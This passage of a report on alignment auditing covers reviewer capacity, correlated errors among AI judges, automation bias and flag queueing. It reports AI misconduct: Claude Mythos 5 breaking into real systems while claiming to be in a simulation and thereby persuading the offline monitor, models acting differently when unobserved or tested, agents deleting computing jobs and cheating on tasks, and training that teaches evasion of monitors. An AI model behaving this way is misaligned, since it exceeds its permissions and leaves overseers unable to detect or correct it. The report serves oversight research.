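Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise this above 1.8. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The task was to decide how one sentence relates to another, and "wrong" meant disagreeing with most of 100 people, so some items may have been ambiguous. But adjusting for how much people disagreed explained little of the panel's poor performance.

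A weaker model may be a more independent second reader. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and a mixed panel of 11 was slightly less accurate on the 400 pairs than the three leading models alone. A weak model might be more useful for suggesting extra flags than for outvoting a strong one. How a reviewer works also matters, since the five security triage agents that Tsegai and colleagues compared missed different attacks even though they all used the same model.

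Rao and Callison-Burch tested a two-stage arrangement in which a fast classifier judged each item and passed the uncertain ones to a language model. On the most confident mistakes of the two classifiers they tried, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% and 86.5% of the time. If the errors had been independent, this would have happened about half the time. The arrangement beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds set using the correct answers, so its main benefit was lower cost. Some of the shared errors may come from the human labels, since raters may have followed conventions that nobody had written down for the models.

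None of these experiments used transcripts of misaligned agents, so the correlation in a real audit could be higher or lower. Given their results, though, independence is a poor assumption for a team that has not measured the correlation.

### A monitor persuaded by the model's reasoning

Two reviewers can also make the same mistake because both read the same misleading text. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the offline monitor accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, and so would probably have missed the break-in. The pipeline's second stage could do little because it only filtered what the monitor had flagged.

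When staff removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half of the actions. Removing the reasoning does not fully solve the problem, because in another of the incidents the monitor would probably have noticed nothing if the model had not remarked on the harm it had caused. An audit team could instead run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without. The errors of two copies of one model given different evidence may be more independent than those of two models from different companies given the same text.

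Other monitors have this problem too. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), researchers read 34 random transcripts for each AI detector they tested. Detectors that missed cheating often relied too heavily on the agent's own view of its work, while those that caught it usually quoted the specific code. Requiring an AI reviewer to quote evidence for each verdict, including "harmless", would at least give a person something to check.

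### Agreement with human labels

Several alignment studies have checked their AI judges against people. Gupta and colleagues scored transcripts for behaviours such as self-preservation. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) rated how models behave in difficult situations, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) looked for violations of a written rubric, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) looked for cheating on machine-learning tasks.

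| Study | Items labelled by people | How researchers chose them | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 40 transcripts | 12 behaviours and varied test settings | rank correlation of 0.86 for the best of 11 judges |
| *Pressure Reveals Character* | 50 scenarios | by AI score: 12 clear passes, 8 clear failures, 30 borderline | same category for 70% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 responses | each matched to one possible violation | 86.7%, against 88.9% between people |
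| *BAITBENCH* | 25 runs with clear verdicts | mostly difficult cases | 76% for each of two judges |

The percentages are not comparable, because two of the samples deliberately included many hard cases. None of them measures a judge's recall on rare misbehaviour, which can be poor even when agreement is high. For example, a judge that dismissed every flag from the loose screen would be right 99% of the time while missing every real case.

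The best judge in the first study agreed with people most often about transcripts with very low or very high scores, although the researchers had refined its instructions using its earlier failures. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, people and the AI judge often gave different reasons for similar scores. The two judges in *BAITBENCH* agreed on 93.6% of all runs, but people reached the same verdict on only 18 of 23 difficult runs where the judges agreed. Agreement between AI judges is therefore weak evidence that a difficult flag needs no human reader.

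Accuracy also depends on whether the transcript contains the evidence. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested judges on programming-contest problems, where cheating is usually visible in the submitted code. On the clear-cut problems, GPT-5 had one false positive and missed no known cheating. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model a sample of 40 cheating and honest runs on more complex tasks. The model missed 65% of the cheating runs and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest ones, which is worse than guessing. It could see what the agent had tried, but not whether the attempt had affected the score. In the hypothetical audit, an AI reviewer with these error rates would still leave more than 6,000 flags for people to check. They would confirm about 5 cases, fewer than with no AI reviewer.

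An AI judge that does well on one kind of material may fail on another. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges of harmful answers against 6,642 human-verified labels. The judges' accuracy often fell almost to chance when the answers came from unfamiliar models or followed different kinds of attack. Alignment audits usually examine a new model, which exposes their judges to some of this shift.

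Judges also differ in how readily they call an answer misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, three judges scored the same 400 answers from a model trained on risky financial advice and rated 9.85%, 5.75% and 0.5% of them as misaligned. A company that changes its AI reviewer between two audits could therefore report a large improvement even if the model had not changed.

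### People who see the AI's verdict

Keeping a person in charge of the final decision does not fully protect an audit from these errors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes how it leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the tool did not flag. A transcript reviewer could make either error, by accepting a mistaken verdict of "harmless" or by reading only the passages the AI reviewer had highlighted.

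*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared an AI checker with majority votes among people at judging whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, and the majority votes 80.6%. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, judging 71.3% correctly against the AI's 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

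The researchers then gave separate groups of people different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. People without help were right 71.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was correct and 61.5% of the time when it was wrong. Those who saw only the AI's search results and quotations from its sources scored 79.3% and 64.0%, so this help was useful when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Those who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored 86% when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

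When raters saw only the AI's quotations, their majority votes on the uncertain sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, higher than people or the AI achieved separately. In a later round, when the raters had become more skilled, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone.

An audit team would want this division of labour, since people handled only 15% of the sentences. But it limits accuracy, because nobody reviewed the sentences where the AI was confident, and those contained about 125 of its roughly 236 mistakes. Even perfect human judgement on the 280 sentences that people did review would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

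The method also requires an AI whose confidence predicts when it is likely to be wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 1,586 items, some of which involved detecting deception or sabotage. Combining people with GPT-5-mini gave 69.3% accuracy, against 68.9% for the model alone, a difference far too small for the study to confirm. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so sending people its least confident cases would in effect have meant choosing cases at random.

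That is a serious problem for the plan to reserve human time for the hardest flags, although a stronger model might judge its own uncertainty better. The participants were also members of the public, so expert auditors might add more. The study's evidence of over-reliance is weaker than Google DeepMind's. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers helped people when the AI was right and had no clear effect when it was wrong.

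AI assistance can work well when it helps people find evidence in long documents. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles, where court attorneys have about four minutes to check files that average 55 pages. They built an assistant that gives a recommendation on each legal requirement and highlights the supporting passages in the file. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without. The gains were largest on requirements that involved a lot of searching.

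These students saw the AI's recommendations and still did better, perhaps because they could check a highlighted passage in seconds. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task unaided. It also cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's advice if they have to decide before seeing it. Radiologists in the Swedish trial similarly read each image before looking at the AI's marks. An audit team could hide the AI reviewer's verdict until the human reviewer has recorded one.

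This kind of assistance increases capacity only modestly. If people spent 25.9% less time on each flag, they could review about 1,620 in 200 hours instead of 1,200, still far short of 10,094. For a much larger gain, the AI reviewer has to dismiss flags without a person reading them.

### Which judgements AI reviewers can take over

AI reviewers can take over judgements that depend only on the record and that a person can quickly check, such as whether an agent contacted an outside address, whether a program simply returns the answers its tests expect, or whether 500 flags have the same cause. They can also find and quote the relevant passage in a long transcript. Their severity scores are good enough for choosing which flags people read first, provided that people also read some lower-ranked ones.

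AI reviewers can dismiss flags in bulk if the behaviour being audited is common enough for people to measure how many real cases the reviewers wrongly dismiss. The audit team would have to repeat that measurement for each new model and whenever it changes the AI reviewer.

For rare and serious behaviour such as sabotage, the evidence does not support letting an AI reviewer dismiss flags by itself. Nobody has measured its recall on enough real cases, its confidence may not show which of its judgments are wrong, and a second model may make the same mistakes. A person should read these flags when there are few enough to do so. Otherwise, two AI reviews, each using different evidence, should both find a flag harmless before anyone discards it.

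People should also make the final judgement about why a model acted as it did and whether its instructions allowed the action. They are not reliable at this either, as Anthropic's first account of the break-ins showed, but the hours saved by AI reviewers would be most useful for cases like that.

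## What the cases share and where they differ

Giving routine reading to AI reviewers frees human hours, but auditors find more problems with those hours only where a shortage of reading was limiting the audit. The table compares eleven cases on that point, and "unknown" means nobody has published the figure. The San Francisco count of hospital alarms covered 48,173 hours of monitoring (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014, *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*). The figures for the Swedish trial cover its whole AI group (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

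| Case | Items screened | Flags | Read by people | Confirmed cases | Time pressure | Truth later learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital monitors, San Francisco | 461 patients, continuously | 2,558,760 alarms | unknown; researchers later checked 12,671 | 1,405 of those checked | minutes or less | usually, within minutes |
| Breast screening, AI group | 53,043 mammograms | 3,800 top scores | all | 338 cancers | low | mostly, within two years |
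| Illinois security centre, four years | unknown amount of traffic | 115.6 million alerts | unknown | 11 attacks, 7 of them through alerts | minutes to hours | sometimes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 audit | about 2,600 sessions, plus other tests | unknown | "hundreds or thousands" | unknown | release date | sometimes, in use |
| Sandbagging check | 1,000 transcripts | 20 | 20 | 1 possible | release date | seldom |
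| OpenAI's coding agents, five months | tens of millions | about 1,000 | unknown | unknown | unknown | seldom |
| Anthropic's coding agents | unknown | about 1% per monitor | about 50 a week | unknown | low | sometimes, if damage shows |
| Training environments | unknown | over 10% | unknown | unknown | high, as models keep training | sometimes, in later behaviour |
| July search for break-ins | 141,006 runs | unknown | unknown | 6 runs | days | seldom |
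| Wider search for break-ins | about 481 million transcripts | 9.2 million | unknown | 7 runs, all already known | weeks | seldom |
| Contractor exchanges | about 133 million | 1,197 | 92 | none | low | seldom |

Only breast screening, the sandbagging check and the contractor search have a figure in every count column of the table. For most of the others, outsiders cannot work out what share of the flags human reviewers read. A flag also means something different in breast screening, where a radiologist reads the unflagged mammograms too and finds some of the cancers there. Searches inside models don't fit the table, because the published tests measure how often investigators identify a planted behaviour, not how many features they read.

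### Where more reading would find more

The binding-constraint test is how much extra reviewer hours alone would find. Only breast screening has a result close to a direct measurement, which is that a second reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. About 49,000 mammograms in the Swedish AI group had a single reading. Reading them all again would take 980 hours at 50 an hour. If that found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000, the total would be about 22, or one for every 45 hours. In the readings they did make, the radiologists found one cancer for every 3.6 hours. A second reading would probably find fewer than 22, because cancer is much rarer among mammograms with low scores. Reviewer time is therefore not the main limit on that programme.

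Many commercial security queues would probably give the opposite result. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) describes Prophet Security's latest survey, in which 250 professionals said their teams left 28% of alerts uninvestigated for lack of time or staff. That wording excludes alerts that a rule closed automatically, which earlier surveys may have counted. 60% of respondents said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident. Respondents could say yes after a single such incident, so the answers show that some uninvestigated alerts are real attacks, but not how many.

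Extra analyst hours would mainly have made the Illinois centre faster. Yang and colleagues report that staff detected 66% of the centre's 227 recorded attacks on the day they happened, and that 65% took more than one analyst to investigate. A larger night shift might have recognised the database intruder well before 7 a.m., but it would have had no relevant alert for four of the 11 recent attacks. Similarly, hospital nurses with one patient reached alarms about three times as fast as nurses with more, but nobody has shown that they caught more emergencies.

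Among the AI companies' cases, the training environments are the clearest example of a reviewer shortage. There was a backlog of flags in spring 2026, so more reviewers would almost certainly have confirmed more faults. The size of the shortage is unknown because Anthropic gives a percentage but not the number of environments. If each review took an hour, one person would need two and a half weeks to review flags on 10% of 1,000 environments, but five years for 10% of 100,000.

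The weekly reading of coding agents' work remains undiagnosed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported what its staff would find further down the list.

### Where more reading would not have helped

The July search missed the fourth break-in because of a gap in coverage, and the design of the earlier tests had left a gap too. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Reviewers can't find behaviour that no test provokes, but they can take milder signs more seriously. For example, Anthropic had already seen Claude Fable 5 justify price-fixing in a business test after calling it unethical.

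People notice some cases without any screening. In the Swedish AI group, radiologists called back 169 of the 1,110 women because of symptoms the women had reported. Users and administrators helped find attacks in Illinois that the network monitor had missed, and Anthropic's staff noticed that an agent had deleted computing jobs. Audits can't count on such reports, because a model may mislead its user without anyone noticing a problem.

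A blind screen would have been the limit if Anthropic had relied on its offline monitor to catch the Mythos 5 break-in.

Reviewers' judgement was the limit for the flawed environments they examined and cleared. Analysts make similar errors even when they have only a few cases to consider. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 12 analysts judged six cases built from real alarms in their own security centre. They were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly. The study is small, but it suggests that adding experienced people would not be enough to prevent these errors.

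Sometimes the reviewer lacks the evidence. The San Francisco monitors recorded seven views of the heart's electrical activity but displayed only two. In 8 of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a single view showed that the heart was beating normally. Often that view was not displayed, so a nurse could have studied the screen carefully and still reached the wrong conclusion.

Reading time did not limit the sandbagging check, the contractor search or the wider search for break-ins either. All three depended more on how much the automated screening missed. Investigators searching inside models often had the evidence they needed and failed to use it.

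### Two readings of scarce attention

People who work on these problems disagree about what the overload means. Some think attention is the scarce resource and designers should build screens around it. The Hacker News (2026) takes this view of the real threats hidden among low-severity alerts, arguing that detection worked but the economics of triage prevented anyone from investigating. The security queues, the backlog of training environments, and the Swedish trial, which was a response to a shortage of radiologists, also support this view.

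The best argument for this reading is that a scan can flag far more transcripts than people can review. In 200 hours, people can review 1,200 transcripts. To flag no more than that from Anthropic's 481 million, a screen could wrongly flag only about one harmless transcript in 400,000. The company's first scan flagged one transcript in 52. AI reviewers can close much of that gap, but people then have to check their work.

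On the other reading, attention only appears scarce because screens are imprecise or aimed at the wrong places. Drew and colleagues supply good evidence of imprecision. The San Francisco monitors could mistake paced heartbeats for an abnormal rhythm unless staff switched on a pacemaker mode, which they had done for only a third of the patients with pacemakers. In computer security, *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) traced much unnecessary work to the design of detection rules. Some rules detected a proxy for the attack instead of the attack itself, repeated the same alert without limit, or did not distinguish failed attacks from successful ones. A security centre that applied better design principles reduced its workload without losing coverage.

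In a survey by the SANS Institute (2026), 24% of security leaders named poor visibility across their organisation as the biggest barrier to their work, more than named staff shortages. They were still a minority, and practitioners described the same problem as too many unconnected alerts. More context would make those alerts quicker to judge, so the finding partly supports both readings.

Better screens cannot remove the whole review burden, because high recall means accepting some false alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* also found that rules matching general characteristics, which security staff believe catch more attacks, add substantially to the workload.

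In the most serious incidents at AI companies, the evidence suggests that screens covered the wrong material, but in the routine work of vetting environments, reviewers' attention was scarce. Fixing the first problem can also lead to the second. When a company starts monitoring material it used to ignore, the same reviewers receive more flags and may not have enough attention for them all.

### Interruptions and queues

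Flagged transcripts usually wait in a queue, but live monitoring of AI models exposes reviewers to interruptions like those hospital staff face. In August, Anthropic deployed a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Stopping the model removes most of the urgency, so reviewers can work through blocked runs in a queue. Hospitals have no equivalent, because they can't pause a patient's condition until a nurse arrives. The drawback of stopping the model is that each false alarm ends a legitimate task.

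Other designs still interrupt the user. In one mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a classifier blocks actions that look dangerous, and after three blocks in a row the software asks the user whether to approve the action. The user is then in much the same position as a clinician facing repeated alerts, and probably wants the task finished, so findings about repeated alerts should apply well here.

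Some review queues have deadlines, such as those for intruder alerts and flags on training environments, but reviewers of old transcripts can put a difficult case aside until they have better evidence.

### Known and undefined targets

Researchers can measure a screen's precision and recall only after they agree on what counts as a case. They largely agree about heart alarms. Drew and colleagues gave their reviewers written criteria. When pairs of reviewers rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%, and reviewers could classify all but 15 of the 12,671 alarms. Biopsies settle most questions about breast cancer.

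Alignment auditors often have to define what they are looking for during the investigation. Anthropic had not closely tracked *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, until the break-ins drew attention to it. Staff then used an AI classifier to search the training records of five models and found milder forms in 1.7% to 4.1% of training episodes, depending on the model and training stage. Prevalence is roughly one in 40 if these milder forms count as cases, but one in 69 million, based on the wider search, if only break-ins do. The two searches covered different material, but most of the difference in prevalence comes from the definition.

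Anthropic does not know how closely the mild forms relate to the severe one. Its researchers also disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, which matters for deciding whether Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems. Reading alone would not settle that. The Swedish method of dividing readers' time therefore suits only behaviours that auditors have already defined and seen many times. A new behaviour may score low simply because the screen was designed to detect something else.

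### Subjects that respond to being watched

Computer security is the closest of the three fields to alignment auditing on this point, because intruders adapt to detection, while tumours and loose electrodes do not. AI models may come to resemble intruders in this way. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the break-in, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also warns that models may learn to recognise tests and behave better during them.

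Training can teach a model to evade a monitor even if the model never plans to. If the model's score drops whenever the monitor catches it cheating, training discourages the cheating that the monitor detects and leaves the rest. The monitor then flags less and less, and may miss most of the cheating that remains. Anthropic modified its classifier for training environments to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. Radiologists don't face this problem, because finding cancer on one woman's mammogram doesn't make the next woman's cancer harder to detect.

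Models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In every one of those runs, the model treated the situation as fake in some way, which may have served as an excuse for the bad behaviour.

In the real break-ins, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. The models left long records of their actions, which made the incidents relatively easy to find once someone searched the right transcripts. A screen that catches every case of this kind could still have low recall for a model that was trying to evade detection.

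## How many flags to send to reviewers

Once a team knows that reviewing limits its audit, it still has to decide how many flags people should read. The decision is easiest for a team that can buy as much reviewing as it wants. Such a team should read a flag whenever

probability that the flag is real × value of catching a real case > cost of the review

Dividing both sides by the value gives a threshold for the probability. If a review takes 10 minutes and the team would spend up to 1,000 minutes to catch one case, it should read every flag with more than a 1% chance of being real. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the real cases they read, each review is less likely to catch one, so the threshold rises to 1.25%.

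Medical researchers judge prediction models by the same trade-off. *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma*, a test of a model that predicts whether liver cancer will return, uses a standard formula:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)

Here n is the number of patients. At a threshold of 1%, the final fraction is 1/99, so finding one true case justifies up to 99 false alarms. Every threshold implies a judgment about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and an audit team that picks a threshold by feel makes that judgment without discussing it.

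The team should apply the rule to each flag, because the average for a whole pile can be misleading. In the hypothetical audit, reviewing all of the loose screen's flags would take 1,682 hours and confirm 76 cases, or one every 22 hours. Suppose the loose screen flags everything the strict one does. The 1,070 flags they share would yield 56 cases, at about three hours each, while the other 9,024 would yield only 20 more, at about 75 hours each. A team willing to spend up to 30 hours per case should review only the shared flags, even though the average for the whole pile is under its limit.

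### Ranking flags when hours are short

Most teams have a fixed number of hours, so the threshold also has to depend on how much they can review. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* recommends that hospitals consider their beds and staff when setting alert thresholds. In *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models for improving palliative and end-of-life care outcomes*, researchers chose the number of alerts they wanted, then found the risk threshold that would produce it.

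When hours are fixed, time spent on one flag is time taken from another. The team should therefore rank flags by expected value per minute and read down the list until the time runs out:

priority = probability that the flag is real × value of catching it ÷ minutes to review it

The priority of the last flag read roughly equals the gain from one more minute of reviewing. If that gain is worth much more than a minute of a reviewer's pay, the team should hire more reviewers.

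Three invented flags show how much the order depends on the inputs.

| Flag | Chance it is real | Value if caught | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a coding task | 50% | 5 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Flattering the user | 90% | 1 | 5 | 0.18 |
| Disabling a monitor | 2% | 100 | 60 | 0.03 |

Ranking by probability alone would put the flattery first, while ranking by value per minute puts the cheating first and the disabled monitor last. If the team valued catching sabotage at 1,000 instead of 100, the disabled monitor's priority would rise to 0.33, moving it to the top. Nobody can measure that value, so the team would be unwise to use the formula to decide whether anyone reads the most serious flags.

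Reading strictly in this order can waste a little time at the end of a shift. A reviewer with an hour left might take a ten-minute flag worth 2 and then not have time for a 60-minute flag worth 9. Finding the best set is a knapsack problem. Over a long list, the simple ranking loses less than the value of the first flag that doesn't fit, and that loss rarely matters.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar ranking on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. They had planted errors in half of the answers. With time for 144 reviews, a queue ordered by the risk of error caught about 142 wrong answers. A second queue, which used the same risk scores but also weighed how easily a reviewer could correct each error and how much it mattered, caught 144. The available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the errors caught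 by the second queue, but only 43 of those caught by the first.

Some of that gain came from the test's design, because the researchers decided in advance which kinds of error were easy to correct. The second queue also left more of the severe errors unread. In one run it left out every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence, because those errors are hard to correct. An audit team shouldn't copy this preference for correctable errors. Even if nobody knows how to repair a model that sabotages its monitors, one confirmed case can stop its release, and the team should count that in the value of catching it.

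### What a budget catches

Reviewers find more in the same number of reviews when the flags are ranked better. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compared two models that select patients for help to avoid a return to hospital. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.73 and 0.85. Staff saw roughly the same number of patients with either model, but the better one predicted many more of the readmissions.

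*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* reports results for a model that uses data from the first six hours of intensive care to predict death within 30 days. To identify 90% of the patients who died, the model had to flag 37 of every 100 patients. When it could flag only 10 of every 100, it identified 52% of those who died, compared with the 10% that random selection would find.

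The same model did worse on a second database, where it had to flag 75 of every 100 patients to identify 90% of deaths. With the budget of 10, it identified only 34%. A budget therefore makes the workload predictable but not the share of cases missed, and auditors of a new model face the same uncertainty.

### When a looser screen is free

A team that reads from the top of a well-ranked list has little reason to use a strict screen. In the hypothetical audit, reviewing the strict screen's 1,070 flags leaves 22 of the 200 hours unused. If the team had used the loose screen and ranked those same flags first, reviewers would have read all of them and then 130 more. They would have confirmed at least as many cases, and the remaining 8,894 flags would only need to be stored. Those flags might be useful later if an incident showed the team what to search for.

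Reviewers who read the loose screen's flags at random rather than in ranked order would confirm about 9 cases instead of 56. A team that can't rank its flags is therefore better off with a strict screen.

A strict screen also helps if volume makes reviewers less careful, but this depends on what they see. If a screen produces 10,000 flags and reviewers open only the top 1,200, the rest can't tire them, but watching the backlog counter climb all day may make them hurry. Hiding the flags below the top 1,200 might avoid this, although nobody seems to have tested it on transcript reviewers.

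A strict threshold also makes sense when a false flag does harm as soon as the screen raises it, as with bedside alarms and Anthropic's automatic blocks on escape attempts.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes another problem with coarse scores. It uses review capacity, rather than a target for precision, to set the share of harmless material that a monitor may flag. In the AI experiments it takes as its model, people could review only 2% of the records. But a monitor that scores from 0 to 10 has only eleven possible scores, so it may have no threshold that fits the review budget. If it gave a 10 to 0.5% of the harmless transcripts in the hypothetical audit, about 5,000 would tie at the top score, and reviewers have time for only 1,200. The team would need a finer score, or a second one to break the ties, to avoid choosing at random again.

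### Backlogs and delay

So far the set of flags has been fixed. A company that monitors its agents every day keeps getting new flags, so how fast they arrive matters.

Suppose 50 flags arrive each day and each takes 20 minutes to review. Two reviewers with six productive hours each can review 36 flags a day, so the backlog grows by 14 a day and reaches 280 after 20 working days. If they review flags in order of arrival, a flag raised on the twentieth day waits nearly eight working days. If they review by priority, they get to urgent flags quickly but never review 28% of all flags. A third reviewer would raise capacity to 54 flags a day, only four more than arrive, so clearing the backlog would take another 70 working days.

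Even a team that can keep up on average will have delays, because flags don't arrive evenly. A reviewer with nothing to do on Monday morning can't save the time for Tuesday afternoon, when ten flags arrive at once. Queueing theory gives the average wait for one reviewer if flags arrive at random and review times vary a good deal:

average wait = average review time × share of time in use ÷ (1 − share of time in use)

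| Share of reviewer's time in use | Average wait before a 20-minute review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 95% | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| 99% | 33 hours |

These are working hours, so the last figure is more than five days. Raising use from 50% to 80% adds an hour to the wait, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds over 26 hours. Two reviewers who share one queue have a shorter wait, averaging about 85 minutes at 90% use, but it still climbs steeply as they approach full capacity.

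A review team needs spare capacity to handle bursts of flags. At 20 minutes per flag, 20 extra flags add 400 minutes of work. A reviewer who is busy for 95% of a six-hour day has 18 spare minutes a day and would need about 22 days to catch up. At 80%, the same reviewer has 72 spare minutes a day and would need less than six days.

If all reviews take about equally long, moving one flag forward in the queue delays others by the same total amount. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), from the US Food and Drug Administration, modelled software that moves suspicious scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. The software saved the most time in busy, short-staffed departments. Some patients wait less and others wait longer, and according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), the balance depends on how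 common the disease is, how long each reading takes and how busy the department is. In an audit, the flags that wait longer are those for behaviours that nobody thought to prioritise.

Delay matters most when the model is still running. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) divides this delay into the time from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, so starting the review sooner would have saved at most three minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

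Their other example is a hypothetical incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff read about 50 a week. Clearing them would take 100 weeks. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that staff could speed up in an emergency. A single incident would also produce many flags with the same cause, so reviewers might understand it after reading a few dozen. The backlog is more worrying if the flags are unrelated, or if flags from a second problem are mixed in with thousands from the first.

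### Policies for a limited team

The number of flags a team gets varies from day to day. The table compares five policies for the two reviewers who can read 36 flags, on a quiet day with 30 flags above the usual threshold and a bad day with 80. A team can combine several of these policies.

| Policy | Quiet day | Bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | read all 30 | read 36, leave 44 waiting |
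| Daily budget | read the 30 and the next 6 below the threshold | read the top 36, drop 44 |
| Severity tiers | read every urgent flag, then the rest | read every urgent flag, then whatever fits |
| Grouping duplicates | read one flag per cause | 31 readings, if 50 flags share one cause |
| Reserved random share | read 4 flags at random and 32 from the top | the same |

A *fixed threshold* has the advantage of sending reviewers more flags when models behave worse, but it ignores how many reviewers are available. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study this problem on social networks, citing Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. Platforms commonly let software remove posts that look clearly harmful and keep those that look clearly harmless, and send everything between two fixed thresholds to reviewers. Posts awaiting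 review pile up on busy days while users continue to see them, and nobody checks the software's decisions just outside the thresholds even when reviewers have time to spare.

Lykouris and Weng replace the fixed thresholds with a rule that takes account of the queue. The software sends a post to a reviewer if

weight × expected harm per hour from deciding automatically × hours the post will stay visible > number of similar posts already waiting

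The rule becomes stricter as the queue grows and looser as it shrinks. It accounts for the spread of possible harm as well as the average, so a kind of post that is usually harmless but occasionally terrible may deserve more review than one that is always mildly doubtful. In simulations, the rule did substantially better than rules that ignore the queue. The researchers also proved that its average loss relative to an ideal policy with the same capacity grows only with the square root of the time posts stay visible. Relying entirely on software, or entirely on people, makes the loss grow at least in proportion to that time.

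In the model, reviewers are always right, which is optimistic even for social media posts. They are sent the uncertain cases because software can act on the clear ones without them. An audit team can't leave its most alarming flags to software, since a person has to confirm them before anyone stops a release. The team should therefore adjust its threshold as the queue grows or shrinks, as the model does, but review the most alarming flags first.

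A *daily budget* protects reviewers from overload. Google's *Being On-Call* sets a maximum of two incidents per 12-hour shift for engineers who respond to service failures, because dealing with an incident properly, including finding its cause and fixing it, takes six hours on average. Google expects a typical shift to have none. If a team exceeds the limit for a quarter, managers have to reduce the load.

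Google's *On-Call* adds a way to keep within the budget. Engineers run each new alert in a test mode for about a week and forecast from how often it goes off how much of the budget it will use. The team then approves or rejects it. The chapter also warns against relaxing thresholds just because alerts are annoying, if those alerts track harm to users. It describes an imaginary team that had a budget of two incidents per shift but regularly received five. Its engineers had time to contain each problem but not to find the cause, so the problems kept returning. An audit team that budgets only for reading time could end up in the same position.

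US federal rules allow one person to examine at most 100 cervical smear slides for cancer cells in 24 hours, and laboratories must not treat this maximum as a target (quoted in ASCT, 2012). Supervisors also set a personal limit for each reader, based on performance, and reassess it every six months. In August 2026 the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, proposed a limit of 80 gynaecological slides over a workday of at least eight hours, which allows six minutes each. No comparable rule exists for people who read AI transcripts, but audits could easily adopt personal limits based on measured performance.

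*Severity tiers* guarantee that someone reads every flag of the most serious kinds, whatever its priority score. Google gives the example of the software company Evernote, which sorts its alerts into those that need action immediately, those that can wait until the next business day, and those that are only for information. The guarantee holds only if the top tier is small enough. If five urgent flags a day take an hour each, they use five of the two reviewers' 12 hours and leave time for 21 ordinary ones. On a day with 13 urgent flags, the team couldn't read them all even if it read nothing else. The tiers also depend on the screen rating severity correctly, which it may not do for a new kind of misbehaviour.

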